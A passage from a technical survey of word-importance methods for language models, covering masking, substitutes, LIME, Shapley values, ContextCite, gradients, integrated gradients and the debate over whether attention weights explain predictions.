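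| Substitute word | The movie was long but visually ok | Text access |
| Noise | The original words, with the vector for "boring" shifted | Weights |
| Trained mask | The movie was (mask) but visually ok | A model trained with masks |

A marker is the simplest replacement, and it keeps the other words in their places. Sridhar and colleagues used "UNKWORDS" with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on medical exam questions. But the model has to infer what the marker means. "REDACTED" might be easier to interpret because it appears in ordinary documents with roughly the intended meaning.

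Sridhar and colleagues correct the model's answers afterwards instead of trying to find a perfect marker. They fit a formula, Wz + b, which takes the model's scores z for the possible answers to a masked question and predicts the answer it gave to the full question. With four possible answers, the formula has only 20 adjustable numbers. Across medical images, text and tables, it often reduced missingness bias more than retraining the model did. Since the same formula applies to every question, it can remove a general lean towards one answer, but it can't restore the information in a missing word. It also needs a short list of possible answers, so it suits classification better than free text.

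Researchers with access to the weights can blank a word more directly. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) sets the word's vector to zero or replaces it with a padding token, which normally fills unused space when a model processes several texts together. It avoids start and end tokens because they can act as attention sinks, positions that attract attention whatever their content. Qwen's padding token is also its end-of-text token, so this precaution fails for Qwen. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) leaves the token in place but blocks every position from attending to it. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* argues that next-token models never learned to treat zero vectors or padding as missing information, so these blanks may be no more neutral than deleting the word.

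### Plausible substitutes

Replacing a word instead of deleting it keeps the text readable. *ReAGent* (Zhao and Shan, 2024) takes its replacements from RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT. It starts with random importance scores. At each step it replaces a random 30 per cent of the input tokens and measures Δp, the fall in the probability of the original next token. It then adds log((1 + Δp) / (1 − Δp)) to the score of each replaced token and subtracts the same amount from the others. If the probability falls by 0.5, the scores change by 1.1. The process stops when the original next token is still among the model's top three predictions without the lowest-scoring 70 per cent of input tokens.

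In one example, GPT-2 predicted "Nashville" after a passage about arriving in Tennessee and staying in a favourite city. ReAGent gave high scores to "Tennessee" and "city" and little weight to an irrelevant sentence between them. Zhao and Shan tested six models with up to 6.7 billion parameters and averaged the results by task and by model. ReAGent beat seven other methods in 17 of 18 comparisons, but the seven didn't include plain leave-one-out.

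Natural-sounding substitutes may not explain this success. When Zhao and Shan used random tokens instead, the results were better for all six models on one of their two measures of faithfulness, and for four of the six on the other. RoBERTa's substitutes were clearly faster, needing an average of 108 to 364 steps, depending on the model, compared with 3,126 to 4,878 for random tokens.

A substitute also has its own meaning, which affects the prediction. Suppose the model gives the film comment a 0.88 probability of being negative. Replacing "boring" with "dull" might lower that to 0.86, and replacing it with "great" might lower it to 0.30. The importance of "boring" would then be 0.02 or 0.58, depending on the substitute.

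Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, avoid choosing by averaging over every token in the vocabulary:

score = log [ P(response | prompt) / Σ P(response | prompt with t in the gap) × B(t) ]

B(t) is the probability that token t belongs in the gap, given the words on both sides. A next-token model only predicts forwards, so Shilpika and colleagues use Bayes' rule to calculate B(t). They multiply the probability of t after the earlier words by the probability of the later words after t, then rescale the results so they add up to 1.

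If only three words could fill the gap, with probabilities of 0.5 for "boring", 0.3 for "dull" and 0.2 for "great", the average probability of "negative" would be 0.76, a fall of 0.12 or a score of 0.15 on the log scale. Because the average includes the original word, a word that is nearly certain from the context scores close to zero even if the model relies on it heavily. The score is a reasonable measure of the information a word adds, but it can mislead someone who wants to know how much the model depends on that word.

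The average requires a calculation for every vocabulary entry at every position, and GPT-2 has about 50,000 entries. Shilpika and colleagues suggest using only the most likely tokens to save time. They tested seven prompts on models with at most 1.7 billion parameters, and in most cases their method did better than or came close to ReAGent, leave-one-out and three other methods.

A token's negative score can help identify a better prompt. One Llama model split "Passage", the first word of a prompt, into two tokens, and the second, "age", got a negative score. The model rated "entence" as more likely in that position, which could be the end of "Sentence". Shilpika and colleagues changed the whole word to "Sentence" and got a more coherent answer. They got the same coherent answer when they replaced only "age", which produced "Passentence".

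### Noise on the word vectors

*Noiser* (Ghasemi Madani, Gema and colleagues, 2025) keeps every word but adds noise to the tokens' vectors, one at a time. For each token, it finds the largest multiple of a random vector that can be added without changing the model's predicted next token. It then takes the smallest of these multiples, adds that amount of noise to each token's vector in turn, and records how much the probability of the original prediction falls. It averages the results over ten random vectors.

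The smallest k belongs to the most fragile token, so using it for every token disturbs them all equally, and disturbing any one of them doesn't change the prediction. Ghasemi Madani and colleagues hope this will keep the altered inputs close to the kind of input the model was trained on. On six models with up to 9 billion parameters, Noiser had the highest average faithfulness on all three tasks. On short factual sentences, it scored 1.81, compared with 0.46 for leave-one-out, where a random ranking scores 0.

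There are reasons to be wary of that lead. An unchanged prediction doesn't show that an input is familiar, as the example of the question "did" showed. The faithfulness test also randomly blanks parts of word vectors, which is closer to Noiser's procedure than to removing a word. And because the noise is small, Noiser measures something closer to the prediction's sensitivity to slight changes in a word than to its dependence on that word, so it doesn't show what the model would have done without the word.

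### Training the model to expect gaps

Another solution is to change the model so that inputs with missing words are normal for it. Feng and colleagues tried an early version of this by further training their models to make uncertain predictions on the nonsensical inputs that input reduction had found. Accuracy on ordinary inputs barely changed. The Tesla question now shrank only to "spend Astor money on?", and questions about paragraphs shrank to an average of 5.0 words instead of 2.3. Training on randomly shortened inputs didn't have this effect.

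Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, train the model to predict as well as possible from the unmasked tokens. Even models like BERT need this training, because their original training masks only a small share of the tokens and they are likely to lose the ability to handle the mask token when fine-tuned on a new task. Madsen and colleagues mask tokens in half of the examples in each training batch, at random rates between 0 and 100 per cent, and leave the other half intact to preserve normal performance. They tested RoBERTa on 16 classification datasets and found that importance scores based on masking became consistently more faithful.

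*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* applies the idea from the start of training. The company Guide Labs built Steerling-8B, a model that learns by restoring masked tokens, with masking that ranges from light to complete. Guide Labs considers a test fair only if training has prepared the model for the altered input, a condition it calls validity. Steerling-8B's average benchmark score was within about 10 per cent of the scores of similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power.

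Guide Labs calculates importance by averaging gradients at points between the mask token's vector and the word's vector, rather than simply swapping in the mask token. It describes those points as states that occurred in training, but training used only whole words and whole mask tokens, so plain masking seems to fit the validity condition better.

Training with masks has the strongest case of these options for a developer who is building a model anyway. It doesn't help explain an existing model, because retraining produces a different model, which may depend on different words. For a closed model, a sensible approach is to delete the word, then try a marker and several substitutes in its place. If a word ranks high every time, broken grammar or one unlucky substitute is unlikely to be the reason.

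## Removing several words together, and explaining longer answers

Leave-one-out misses "boring" and "dull" because it never removes both at once. Running the model on texts with several words missing reveals their joint effect, but a method then has to turn the results into a score for each word. LIME fits a simple formula to the results from a random sample of shortened texts. Shapley values average a word's effect over every order in which the words could be added to the text.

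### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. It works with any classifier that returns a probability. For a text, the steps are:

1. Pick at random how many words to drop, then pick the words at random.
2. Run the classifier on what remains and record the probability of the label.
3. Weight the result by exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance between the shortened text and the full one, and σ controls how fast the weight falls with distance.
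4. After several thousand repetitions, choose K words and fit a formula that predicts the probability by adding up one number for each chosen word that is present.

Those numbers are the importance scores. LIME records only whether a word is present, so it removes every copy of "boring" together. This handles exact repetition but not synonyms.

Ribeiro and colleagues tried LIME on a classifier that sorts newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism". The classifier was right on 94 per cent of the test posts, but for one post LIME gave high scores to "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training examples, and 99 per cent of those were in the atheism class. The classifier had learned a quirk of the message headers, which could not be seen from its accuracy.

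A formula that only adds a fixed amount for each word can't describe every model. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful formula of this kind if the model is highly non-linear close to the input, and they suggest reporting how well the formula fits the sampled texts. In the example of the two synonyms, the probability of "negative" is 0.95 with both words, 0.93 with only one and 0.30 with neither. If all four versions of the text count equally, the best fit starts at 0.45 and adds 0.325 for each word. Both words now get substantial credit, but the formula predicts an impossible probability of 1.10 for the full text.

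The scores also depend on the weights. Suppose the full text has a weight of 1, each text with one synonym missing has 0.5, and the text with neither synonym has 0.1. Each word's score then drops from 0.325 to 0.14. Giving more weight to texts that resemble the original moves LIME's scores closer to those from leave-one-out, where each word scored 0.02. Two people who choose different values of σ can therefore get quite different scores from the same model.

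### Shapley values

Shapley values replace the choice of weights with a rule from game theory. The method starts with none of the words, adds them one at a time, and records how much each one changes the prediction. A word's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders.

| Order | "boring" adds | "dull" adds |
|---|---|---|
| "boring" first | 0.63 | 0.02 |
| "dull" first | 0.02 | 0.63 |
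| Average | 0.325 | 0.325 |

Each word gets half of (0.63 + 0.02), or 0.325. The two scores sum to 0.65, the difference between the prediction with both words and the prediction with neither.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, give the general formula. For a text of n words,

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of words that excludes word i, |S| is the number of words in S, and v(S) is the model's output when only the words in S are present. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the words in which exactly the words in S come before word i.

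The fractions add up to 1/n for each size of set. In a 120-word review, the leave-one-out result therefore has a weight of only 1/120 in a word's Shapley value, and most of the rest comes from texts with large parts missing. These texts let the method detect redundant words, but the model's predictions on such broken text may mean little.

Lundberg and Lee show that Shapley values are the only additive scores with three properties:

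- The scores account for the whole prediction.
- A feature that is absent from the input scores zero.
- If the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination, the feature's score doesn't fall.

With its usual weights, LIME violates the first or third property. These properties are sensible rules for dividing credit, but measuring dependence still requires the leave-one-out score.

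### What sampling saves

An exact calculation needs the model's output for every subset of the words, which takes 2ⁿ runs for n words. The seven-word film comment has 128 subsets, a 20-word comment has about a million, and a 120-word review has about 10³⁶. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit at about 20 features.

The usual remedy is to sample orders at random. The average over the sample is right in expectation, and its variance is inversely proportional to the number of orders, so halving the typical error takes four times as many orders. A hundred orders of a 120-word review need about 12,000 runs, compared with 121 for leave-one-out. But a few orders are often enough to expose a redundant pair. The chance that "boring" comes after "dull" in all of five random orders is 1 in 32.

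Lundberg and Lee's own shortcut, Kernel SHAP, uses the same kind of linear fit as LIME with different weights. A text that keeps s of the n words gets the weight

(n − 1) / [ C(n, s) × s × (n − s) ]

where C(n, s) is the number of subsets of that size. For the film comment, a text with one word present or one word missing has a weight of 0.143, and a text with three or four words has 0.014. The weight is infinite for the full text and the empty one, which forces the formula to match the model at both ends and rules out predictions like 1.10. With these weights, a fit to all the subsets gives exactly the Shapley values. A fit to a sample approximates them, and in Lundberg and Lee's experiments it needed fewer runs than sampling orders did for similar accuracy.

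Training a second network to predict the scores can spread the computation over many inputs. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026), which divides credit between the words of a question and the parts of an image, describes one such method, FastSHAP. Each new explanation then takes little computation, though its quality depends on how accurately the second network predicts the scores.

### Scoring a fixed answer

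To explain a written answer, *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) keeps the original answer fixed, as Liu and colleagues did, but removes random subsets of sentences from the supplied context instead of one passage at a time. It keeps or drops each sentence with equal probability, then records the probability p of the original answer. It converts p to log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), which suit an additive formula because they have no upper or lower limit.

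Finally, ContextCite fits the formula with LASSO, a form of regression that sets small coefficients to exactly zero. It can therefore work with fewer runs than there are sentences if only a few sentences matter. In one example, a question about the weather in Antarctica, 32 runs were enough for a context of 98 sentences. Two sentences were mainly responsible for the answer, and the effect of removing both was close to the sum of the effects of removing each one separately.

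ContextCite can also explain one statement within a longer answer. It measures the probability of that statement given the context, the question and the answer up to that point. The earlier part of the answer stays in place when parts of the context are removed. If the model names a city in its first sentence and repeats it in the third, the probability of the third sentence may barely change, even though the city's name came from the context.

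ContextCite looks for text that caused a statement, whether or not that text supports it. If a model misreads a sentence and writes something false, a search for supporting evidence could find nothing, but ContextCite should identify the misread sentence. When a malicious instruction was hidden in the context, ContextCite ranked it as the most influential source more than 95 per cent of the time.

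Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on question answering and news summaries with two small models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini. With 32 runs, it matched or beat leave-one-out, attention weights, gradients and a measure of text similarity. Part of that result must come from removing several sentences together, because leave-one-out directly measures which single sentence's removal lowers the answer's log probability most, and no other method can beat it at finding that sentence.

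Heavy repetition is still a problem. Suppose a context contains four copies of a sentence and any one is enough to produce the answer. A copy matters only when the other three are missing, which happens in one in eight random subsets. Each copy's coefficient would therefore be about an eighth of the full effect, compared with a quarter for its Shapley value, and LASSO might shrink the coefficient to zero.

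The amount of computation matters more as contexts get longer. In *Tokengeist* (2026), which traces influence through conversations with AI agents, each use of ContextCite took 64 runs over the conversation, while scoring by attention took one. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, reduce the computation needed for leave-one-out. They lower each token's weight slightly by adjusting the model's attention scores, and use gradients along random directions to estimate the effect of removing the token completely. They prove that the number of model evaluations needed depends on the acceptable error and not on the length of the prompt, as long as the model's response to these adjustments is smooth enough.

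That could save a great deal on prompts with thousands of tokens. But the method needs access to the weights, and Liaw and colleagues tested it only on a small retrieval task with a one-billion-parameter model. It also estimates the effect of deleting one token at a time, so redundant tokens would still score close to zero.

The averaging score of Shilpika and colleagues also uses a fixed answer. On four tests of faithfulness, most of which remove or keep the top-ranked tokens, it usually beat or came close to methods including LIME and two based on gradients. The comparison covered only seven prompts, too few to establish a ranking, and its deletion test replaced tokens instead of deleting them, which may favour a score built on replacement. The score's clearest advantage over LIME is that it has no settings to choose, but it takes far more computing time.

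### When the answer varies between runs

Chatbots usually pick each token at random according to the model's probabilities, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Explaining a fixed answer avoids this problem but covers only one of the answers the model might have written. When Shilpika and colleagues studied random sampling, they ran each prompt 500 times and explained the most common answer.

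Randomness also affects Shapley values calculated from newly generated answers. *llmSHAP* (2025) shows that the scores may no longer add up to the total, and that two words with the same role may get different scores, because the same subset of words can produce a different answer each time. Reusing the first answer for each subset fixes both problems, but the scores still depend on what those first answers happened to be.

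Comparing many answers is safer. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, need only the text of the answers. They swap a word for a near-synonym, collect about 40 answers to each version of the prompt, and convert every answer into a vector that represents its meaning. They then calculate the energy distance between the two groups:

E = 2 × (average distance between groups) − (average distance within each group, added together)

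If answers to the two prompts differ by 0.30 on average, and answers to the same prompt differ by 0.20 for one prompt and 0.22 for the other, then E is 2 × 0.30 − 0.20 − 0.22 = 0.18. If the swap has no effect, all three averages are about equal and E is close to zero. To see whether a value of E could be due to chance, Rauba and colleagues shuffle the answers between the two groups hundreds of times and count how often the shuffled groups give an E at least as large as the original.

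For a 100-word prompt with three synonyms per word, this requires about 12,000 answers. Because it uses near-synonyms, it also measures sensitivity to wording more than dependence. Synonyms make more sense for finding details that shouldn't matter, such as a person's name in a request for legal advice. To measure dependence, the same comparison can be made after deleting the word instead of replacing it.

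Rauba and colleagues found that word rankings differed widely between seven models. Correlations between models ranged from −0.07 to 0.44, with only 0.14 between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. They attribute the differences to the models, but some of them could be noise. In their medical example, none of the five top-ranked words had a statistically significant effect, and rankings of words with little effect would differ anyway.

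Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, also use only text. They collect prompts and answers from the model and train a separate network to tell genuine pairs from mismatched ones, rather than comparing groups of sampled answers. That network helps train another, which picks out the prompt sentences behind a given sentence of the answer. The training takes 20,000 queries and later explanations take none, while their text-only version of LIME takes 1,000 queries per prompt, so the new method uses fewer queries in total after 20 prompts.

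LIME was more faithful than the trained network, though. Rezaee and colleagues asked models to write biographies from lists of facts, then measured how much better a sentence was preserved when the model saw only the facts a method had selected than when it saw only the others. On their preferred measure, LIME scored 0.131 for Llama and 0.250 for Gemma, against 0.108 and 0.228 for the trained network. The gap was much wider on their other two measures. A network trained on pairs learns which sentences tend to go together, which isn't quite the same as what the model would write if a sentence were missing.

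### Token, word, phrase or sentence

All these methods can score units of any size, and the size greatly affects how much computation they need. The figures in the table are for a hypothetical 120-word review with 160 tokens, 30 phrases and 8 sentences.

| Unit | Runs for leave-one-out | Runs for exact Shapley values |
|---|---|---|
| Token | 161 | about 10⁴⁸ |
| Word | 121 | about 10³⁶ |
| Phrase | 31 | about 1 billion |
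| Sentence | 9 | 256 |

Tokens are rarely a good choice for readers, because a score for half a word is hard to interpret. Words are easy to highlight, but a phrase such as "not good" has a meaning that neither word has alone. Sentences are easy to read, and removing one leaves the remaining text grammatical, but a high score doesn't show which part of the sentence mattered.

*CafGa* (Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) lets users divide the input into segments themselves. It removes the segments in different combinations, asks the model for ten answers each time, and records the share that pass a test such as containing "no". It then estimates Shapley values with Kernel SHAP. Ten answers give a rough estimate of the share, with a typical error of about 0.16 if the true share is 0.5.

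In a demonstration, GPT-4o-mini advises a customer who dislikes raw meat against a restaurant that serves only steak tartare. Scores for whole sentences identified the two relevant sentences but didn't show whether the advice depended on tartare being the only dish. Splitting those sentences into phrases such as "signature and only dish" gave that detail high importance and raised the explanation's fidelity score from 0.77 to 0.96. The fidelity score measures how quickly the prediction changes as the top-ranked segments are removed, relative to the number of words removed. Smaller segments make a high score easier to reach, because the test can remove the important words without removing the rest of the sentence.

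In the user study, ten people made explanations with the tool, and four people who work with AI compared them with the output of two automatic methods. The judges preferred the human-made explanations 64 per cent of the time, against 28 per cent for MExGen, which starts with large units and splits the most important ones, and 8 per cent for PartitionSHAP. The preference was strongest for questions that combine several facts, where Boyle and colleagues think people divided the text more sensibly than the software did. There were only four judges, and their preferences are better evidence that an explanation is readable than that it is faithful.

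For a long prompt, it makes sense to start with large units and split only the important ones, as Liu and colleagues did. However, this can miss something important in a low-scoring sentence, especially if another sentence repeats it. Where repetition is obvious, the repeated parts can be grouped into one unit. For example, if "boring" and "dull" form one unit, even leave-one-out gives the pair its full 0.65.

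## Reading importance from gradients and attention weights

Deleting, masking and sampling all require running the model again on altered text. Someone with access to the model's parameters can skip most of those runs. One forward run and one backward run give the gradient for every word, and the forward run alone gives the attention weights. These numbers are useful only if they reflect what the output depended on, and researchers have argued for years about whether they do, especially for attention.

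### Saliency

Two papers by Li and colleagues are often confused because both can be cited as "Li et al., 2016". One is the 2015 paper on derivatives, presented at the NAACL conference in June 2016, and the other is the erasure paper of that December. Chen and Hovy co-wrote only the derivatives paper, and Monroe co-wrote only the erasure paper.

A network's score for a label is a complicated function of the word vectors, but very close to the actual input it behaves almost like a straight line. Li and colleagues use that approximation:

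S_c(e) ≈ w · e + b, where w = ∂S_c / ∂e

Here e is a word's vector, S_c is the score of the correct label c, and b is a constant. The vector w contains one slope for each number in e, and the saliency of that number is the absolute value of its slope, |w|. Either averaging these absolute values or taking the length of w gives a single score for the word.

Because the saliency score leaves out the word's vector e, a word can score well above zero while contributing nothing in the straight-line formula. Suppose the vector for "boring" is (2, −1) and the slopes are 0.3 and 0.6. The average saliency is 0.45, but the word's contribution is 2 × 0.3 + (−1) × 0.6 = 0. Another method, input × gradient, multiplies each slope by the matching number in the vector and adds the results, which estimates the word's contribution instead of the prediction's sensitivity to it.

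Li and colleagues drew the saliencies as heatmaps, with a row for each word and a cell for each of the 60 numbers in its vector. They trained a simple recurrent network, an LSTM and a bidirectional LSTM on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. For "I hate the movie", "hate" had high saliency in all three. Saliency was more concentrated on "hate" in the LSTM than in the simple network, and in the bidirectional LSTM the other words had almost none. When they added "that I saw last night", "hate" still stood out, though in the simple network some words unrelated to sentiment did too.

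The networks differed most on "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting". The simple network misleadingly highlighted only the second clause, the LSTM highlighted the first, and the bidirectional LSTM highlighted both "hate the movie" and "plot is interesting". Li and colleagues suggest that the gates in the LSTMs filter out irrelevant words. They may be right, but three sentences built around an obvious cue word are weak evidence. The only real check on the highlighting method, running the second clause by itself, also counted against the method.

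The paper is also slightly inconsistent, because its definition uses the derivative of the label's score while its heatmaps show the derivative of the loss. If the score is the label's probability, both rank the words of a sentence identically, because using the loss only divides every derivative by that same probability. If it is the raw score before softmax, the rankings can differ, because the loss also depends on the other labels' scores.

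Li and colleagues applied saliency to generated text too. They trained a network on 4 million English sentences to read a sentence and write it out again, and computed the saliency of every preceding word at each step. When the network was about to write "hate", the part of the input around "hate" had the highest saliency. Later in the sentence, the words it had already written mattered more. Its prediction of "boring" was more sensitive to the "plot is" it had just produced than to "boring" in the original sentence.

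### When the slope is flat

A slope describes only the immediate neighbourhood of the input, which causes trouble when the output has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan give a minimal example in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017):

f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x)

The function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2, the gradient is 0, so saliency gives x no importance, although raising x from 0 to 2 is the only reason the output is 1. Input × gradient also fails, since 2 × 0 is 0. The same saturation caused leave-one-out to miss "dull" and "boring" and gave both words a slope of zero in the toy scorer.

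Sundararajan and colleagues solve this with integrated gradients. They choose a baseline input x′ that stands for the absence of information, move in a straight line from the baseline to the real input, and average the gradient along the way:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

F is the model's output, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input. For the example, with a baseline of 0, the path visits the points 2α. The gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second half, so its average is 0.5. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives

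IG(2) = 2 × 0.5 = 1

which is exactly how much the output rose. The scores always satisfy completeness, the rule that credit must add up to the whole change in the output. For the toy scorer, they match the credit column exactly.

Software approximates the integral by adding up gradients at evenly spaced points. Five points give 0.8 for the example above, and 25 give 0.96. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the total within 5 per cent of the correct value, though a translation system needed 100 to 1,000. They recommend checking the total each time, which is easy because completeness determines the correct total. Using 20 points or more reduces the method's speed advantage, and leave-one-out can need less computation for a short comment.

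The baseline is harder to choose. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues use a vector of zeros for every word, though they acknowledge that this is not a valid input. They argue that it works because training tends to give unimportant words short vectors, so a zero vector naturally represents a word with no importance. This argument is reasonable for a network that learned its own word vectors for one task, but it seems weaker for a large language model, where a common word may be unimportant in one sentence and decisive in the next. The intermediate points on the path from the baseline to the input are scaled-down word vectors, which also don't correspond to any text.

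Methods that satisfy completeness can still divide the credit differently. For the function min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller value at every point on the path. Shapley values give each input half, because the output stays at zero until both are present. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference between the two somewhat subjective. They prove that integrated gradients is the only method in its family that always treats interchangeable inputs alike. Sarpong and Commey report three further proofs that start from other sets of rules, but point out that each proof fixes the kind of method in advance, so the choice of the straight path still depends on assumptions.

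Sundararajan and colleagues applied the method to a network that predicts what type of answer a question calls for, and found a fault that accuracy figures would be unlikely to reveal. Most of the high scores made sense, such as those for "how many" when the question called for a number, but the network also treated "charles" as a sign of a yes/no question.

### Which output to differentiate

For a sentiment classifier with a few labels, the obvious choice is to differentiate the score of the predicted label. A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, and the gradient of a single token's score mixes several reasons for choosing it. Contrastive explanations separate these reasons by comparing the chosen token with a specific alternative. In *Unveiling and Manipulating Prompt Influence in Large Language Models*, Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2024) use the prompt "Amanda was respected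 by some", which a model continues with "waitresses". "Some" explains why the model wrote "waitresses" rather than "waitress", and "respected" explains why it didn't write "pictures". To compute a contrastive explanation with gradients, one differentiates the difference between the two tokens' scores.

In open-ended writing, there may be no particular output token to explain. *Jacobian Scopes* includes gradient methods that measure a word's effect on the whole set of next-token probabilities. It tested them on six models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families by removing the top-ranked tokens and measuring how much the model's confidence fell. The methods did well with a single backward pass. The main exception was one Gemma model on a translation task, where integrated gradients with 20 points did better.

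Feng, Zhou and colleagues object that gradients rely on a linear approximation, which they expect to get worse as models gain layers. The success of *Jacobian Scopes* suggests that the approximation can still be accurate enough to rank tokens, at least in models with up to 4 billion parameters.

### How a model computes attention weights

Attention lets a model combine information from different positions in a text. In the simplest arrangement, the model has a vector hₜ for each position t and a query vector q that represents what it is looking for. It calculates a score for how well each hₜ matches q, often by multiplying the two vectors together and dividing by the square root of their length. Softmax turns those scores into weights αₜ, just as it turns output scores into probabilities, and the model then takes a weighted sum:

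output = Σ αₜ hₜ

If three positions score 2, 0 and 0, their weights are 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. A reader who sees 79 per cent next to "boring" will naturally take it as the word's share of the decision. The number is part of the model's calculation, needs no extra computation, and is available for every word. The erasure paper called attention "an important way to explain the workings of neural models", and Jain and Wallace quote this line as the common view before testing it.

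But α weights the vector hₜ, not the word itself. In the networks first studied in this dispute, a bidirectional LSTM processed the whole text before the attention layer, so the vector at "was" could already contain information about "waste" a few words away.

### Different weights, same prediction

Jain and Wallace (2019) argue in *Attention is not Explanation* that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should lead to a different prediction. Jain and Wallace trained bidirectional LSTMs with one attention layer on sentiment, news topics, medical records, question answering and inference between sentences.

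They ranked the words of each text by attention, by gradient and by leave-one-out, and compared the rankings using Kendall's τ. τ is the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. On IMDB film reviews, attention had an average τ of 0.37 with gradients and about 0.30 with leave-one-out. At 0.37, two rankings disagree on nearly a third of all pairs. On posts about hockey and baseball, τ was around 0.1.

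Long texts contain many irrelevant words, and the arbitrary ranking of these words lowers τ. Jain and Wallace acknowledge this, but the noise should lower every comparison equally, and gradients and leave-one-out agreed with each other considerably better than either did with attention. When Jain and Wallace replaced the LSTM with a simple layer that processes each word separately, τ between attention and gradients on IMDB rose to about 0.65. Attention weights were therefore a much better guide to which words mattered when each word's vector hadn't mixed in information from other words.

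Jain and Wallace kept a trained network's vectors and changed only its attention weights. They shuffled the weights at random 100 times per text, and in many cases the prediction barely changed even though one word had originally received most of the attention. They then searched for the weights that differed most from the originals while keeping the prediction within 0.01 of its original value. In one negative film review, the largest original weight was on "waste" in the phrase "what a waste of time". Putting the largest weight on "was" instead gave the same prediction, a 0.01 probability that the review was positive.

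They measured the difference between two sets of weights with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 for identical sets to 0.69 for sets with nothing in common. For many texts, the divergence came close to the maximum. The clearest exception was records of patients with diabetes, where a few words reveal the diagnosis and moving attention away from those words did change the prediction.

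This shows that more than one heatmap can be compatible with a prediction, but not that "waste" was unimportant. If the LSTM had copied information about "waste" into the vector at "was", both heatmaps could reflect information about the same word. Jain and Wallace concede that the trained attention layer might be unlikely to produce their alternative weights, and that a prediction may have several adequate explanations.

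### Removing weights and watching the decision

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, used an easier test of attention: whether a weight reflects the importance of the vector it multiplies, ignoring everything the network did to the words beforehand. They set the highest weight to zero, rescaled the others to sum to 1, and checked whether the predicted label changed. For comparison, they did the same with another weight chosen at random.

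The table shows the percentage of test documents whose label changed, in networks that combine words into sentences and then attend to the sentences.

| Dataset | Highest weight removed | Random weight removed |
|---|---|---|
| Yahoo Answers | 9.2 | 1.8 |
| IMDB | 14.4 | 3.6 |
| Amazon | 10.3 | 5.4 |
| Yelp | 10.4 | 3.4 |

Removing the highest weight changed the label two to five times as often as removing a random one, so the weights carry some information. But the label stayed the same at least 85 per cent of the time, which Serrano and Smith found surprising because most of the documents have ten sentences or fewer. Part of the reason must be repetition, as they suggest, and that is a weakness of removing one thing at a time rather than of attention.

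Their better test removed several attention weights, from the highest down, until the label changed. They repeated it with two other rankings, one by the gradient of the decision with respect to each attention weight and the other by that gradient multiplied by the weight. A ranking that needs more removals to change the label has put less important items near the top. In all 16 networks with an encoder (the part that mixes information between words), the gradient ranking changed the label with fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as the attention ranking did. Multiplying by the attention weight improved the gradient ranking only slightly.

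The encoder made a large difference here too. Networks whose encoder covered the whole text often kept the same label until most of the vectors were removed, while those whose encoder covered only neighbouring words changed labels much sooner. Without an encoder, attention ranked the words about as well as gradients did, or better. Both papers therefore found attention most reliable in simple networks, which few people need it to explain.

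This experiment seems the most informative of the 2019 experiments about attention as a ranking. It compares rankings by their effect on the decision, without assuming that any of them is correct. However, it tests vectors inside the network, so even a perfect result would not have shown that the corresponding words mattered.

### What a fair alternative must be

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accepted Jain and Wallace's finding that attention agrees poorly with gradients and leave-one-out, but objected to how they found alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from the layer that computes them and searched afresh for every text. An average IMDB review has 179 tokens, and it is unsurprising that a search over 179 weights can reproduce a single probability. Wiegreffe and Pinter argued that a fair alternative must come from a whole trained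 model that produces different weights for every text by the same rules.

Wiegreffe and Pinter first checked whether the networks needed attention at all, by fixing all the weights to be equal. The F1 score, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, fell by less than 0.01 on the two news datasets, by 0.023 on IMDB, and by 0.069 on the diabetes dataset. Where equal weights do just as well, different weights will give the same prediction, so they dropped the news datasets from the debate.

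They also trained eight copies of each network from different random starting points. On negative diabetes records, attention weights varied widely between copies, so the alternative weights that Jain and Wallace found there are less surprising. The variation is still a problem for anyone reading a heatmap, because if retraining the same network gives similar predictions but a different heatmap, the heatmap may have little to do with why the record got its label.

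Finally, they trained the kind of alternative they had called for. They rewarded a new network for matching the original's predictions and for attending to different places:

loss = difference in predictions − λ × difference in attention weights

A larger λ pushes the weights further apart. On all four remaining datasets, they found networks about as accurate as the original, with an average divergence above 0.4 out of a maximum of 0.69. So alternatives exist even under the stricter rules, but they are less extreme than those of Jain and Wallace. In one film review, the per-text search had put all the attention on a single arbitrary word, while the trained network spread it over several.

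Wiegreffe and Pinter then tested whether the alternative weights were as useful as the originals. They built a simple classifier that processes each word independently of its neighbours, then combines the words using weights supplied from outside. The table gives its F1 scores.

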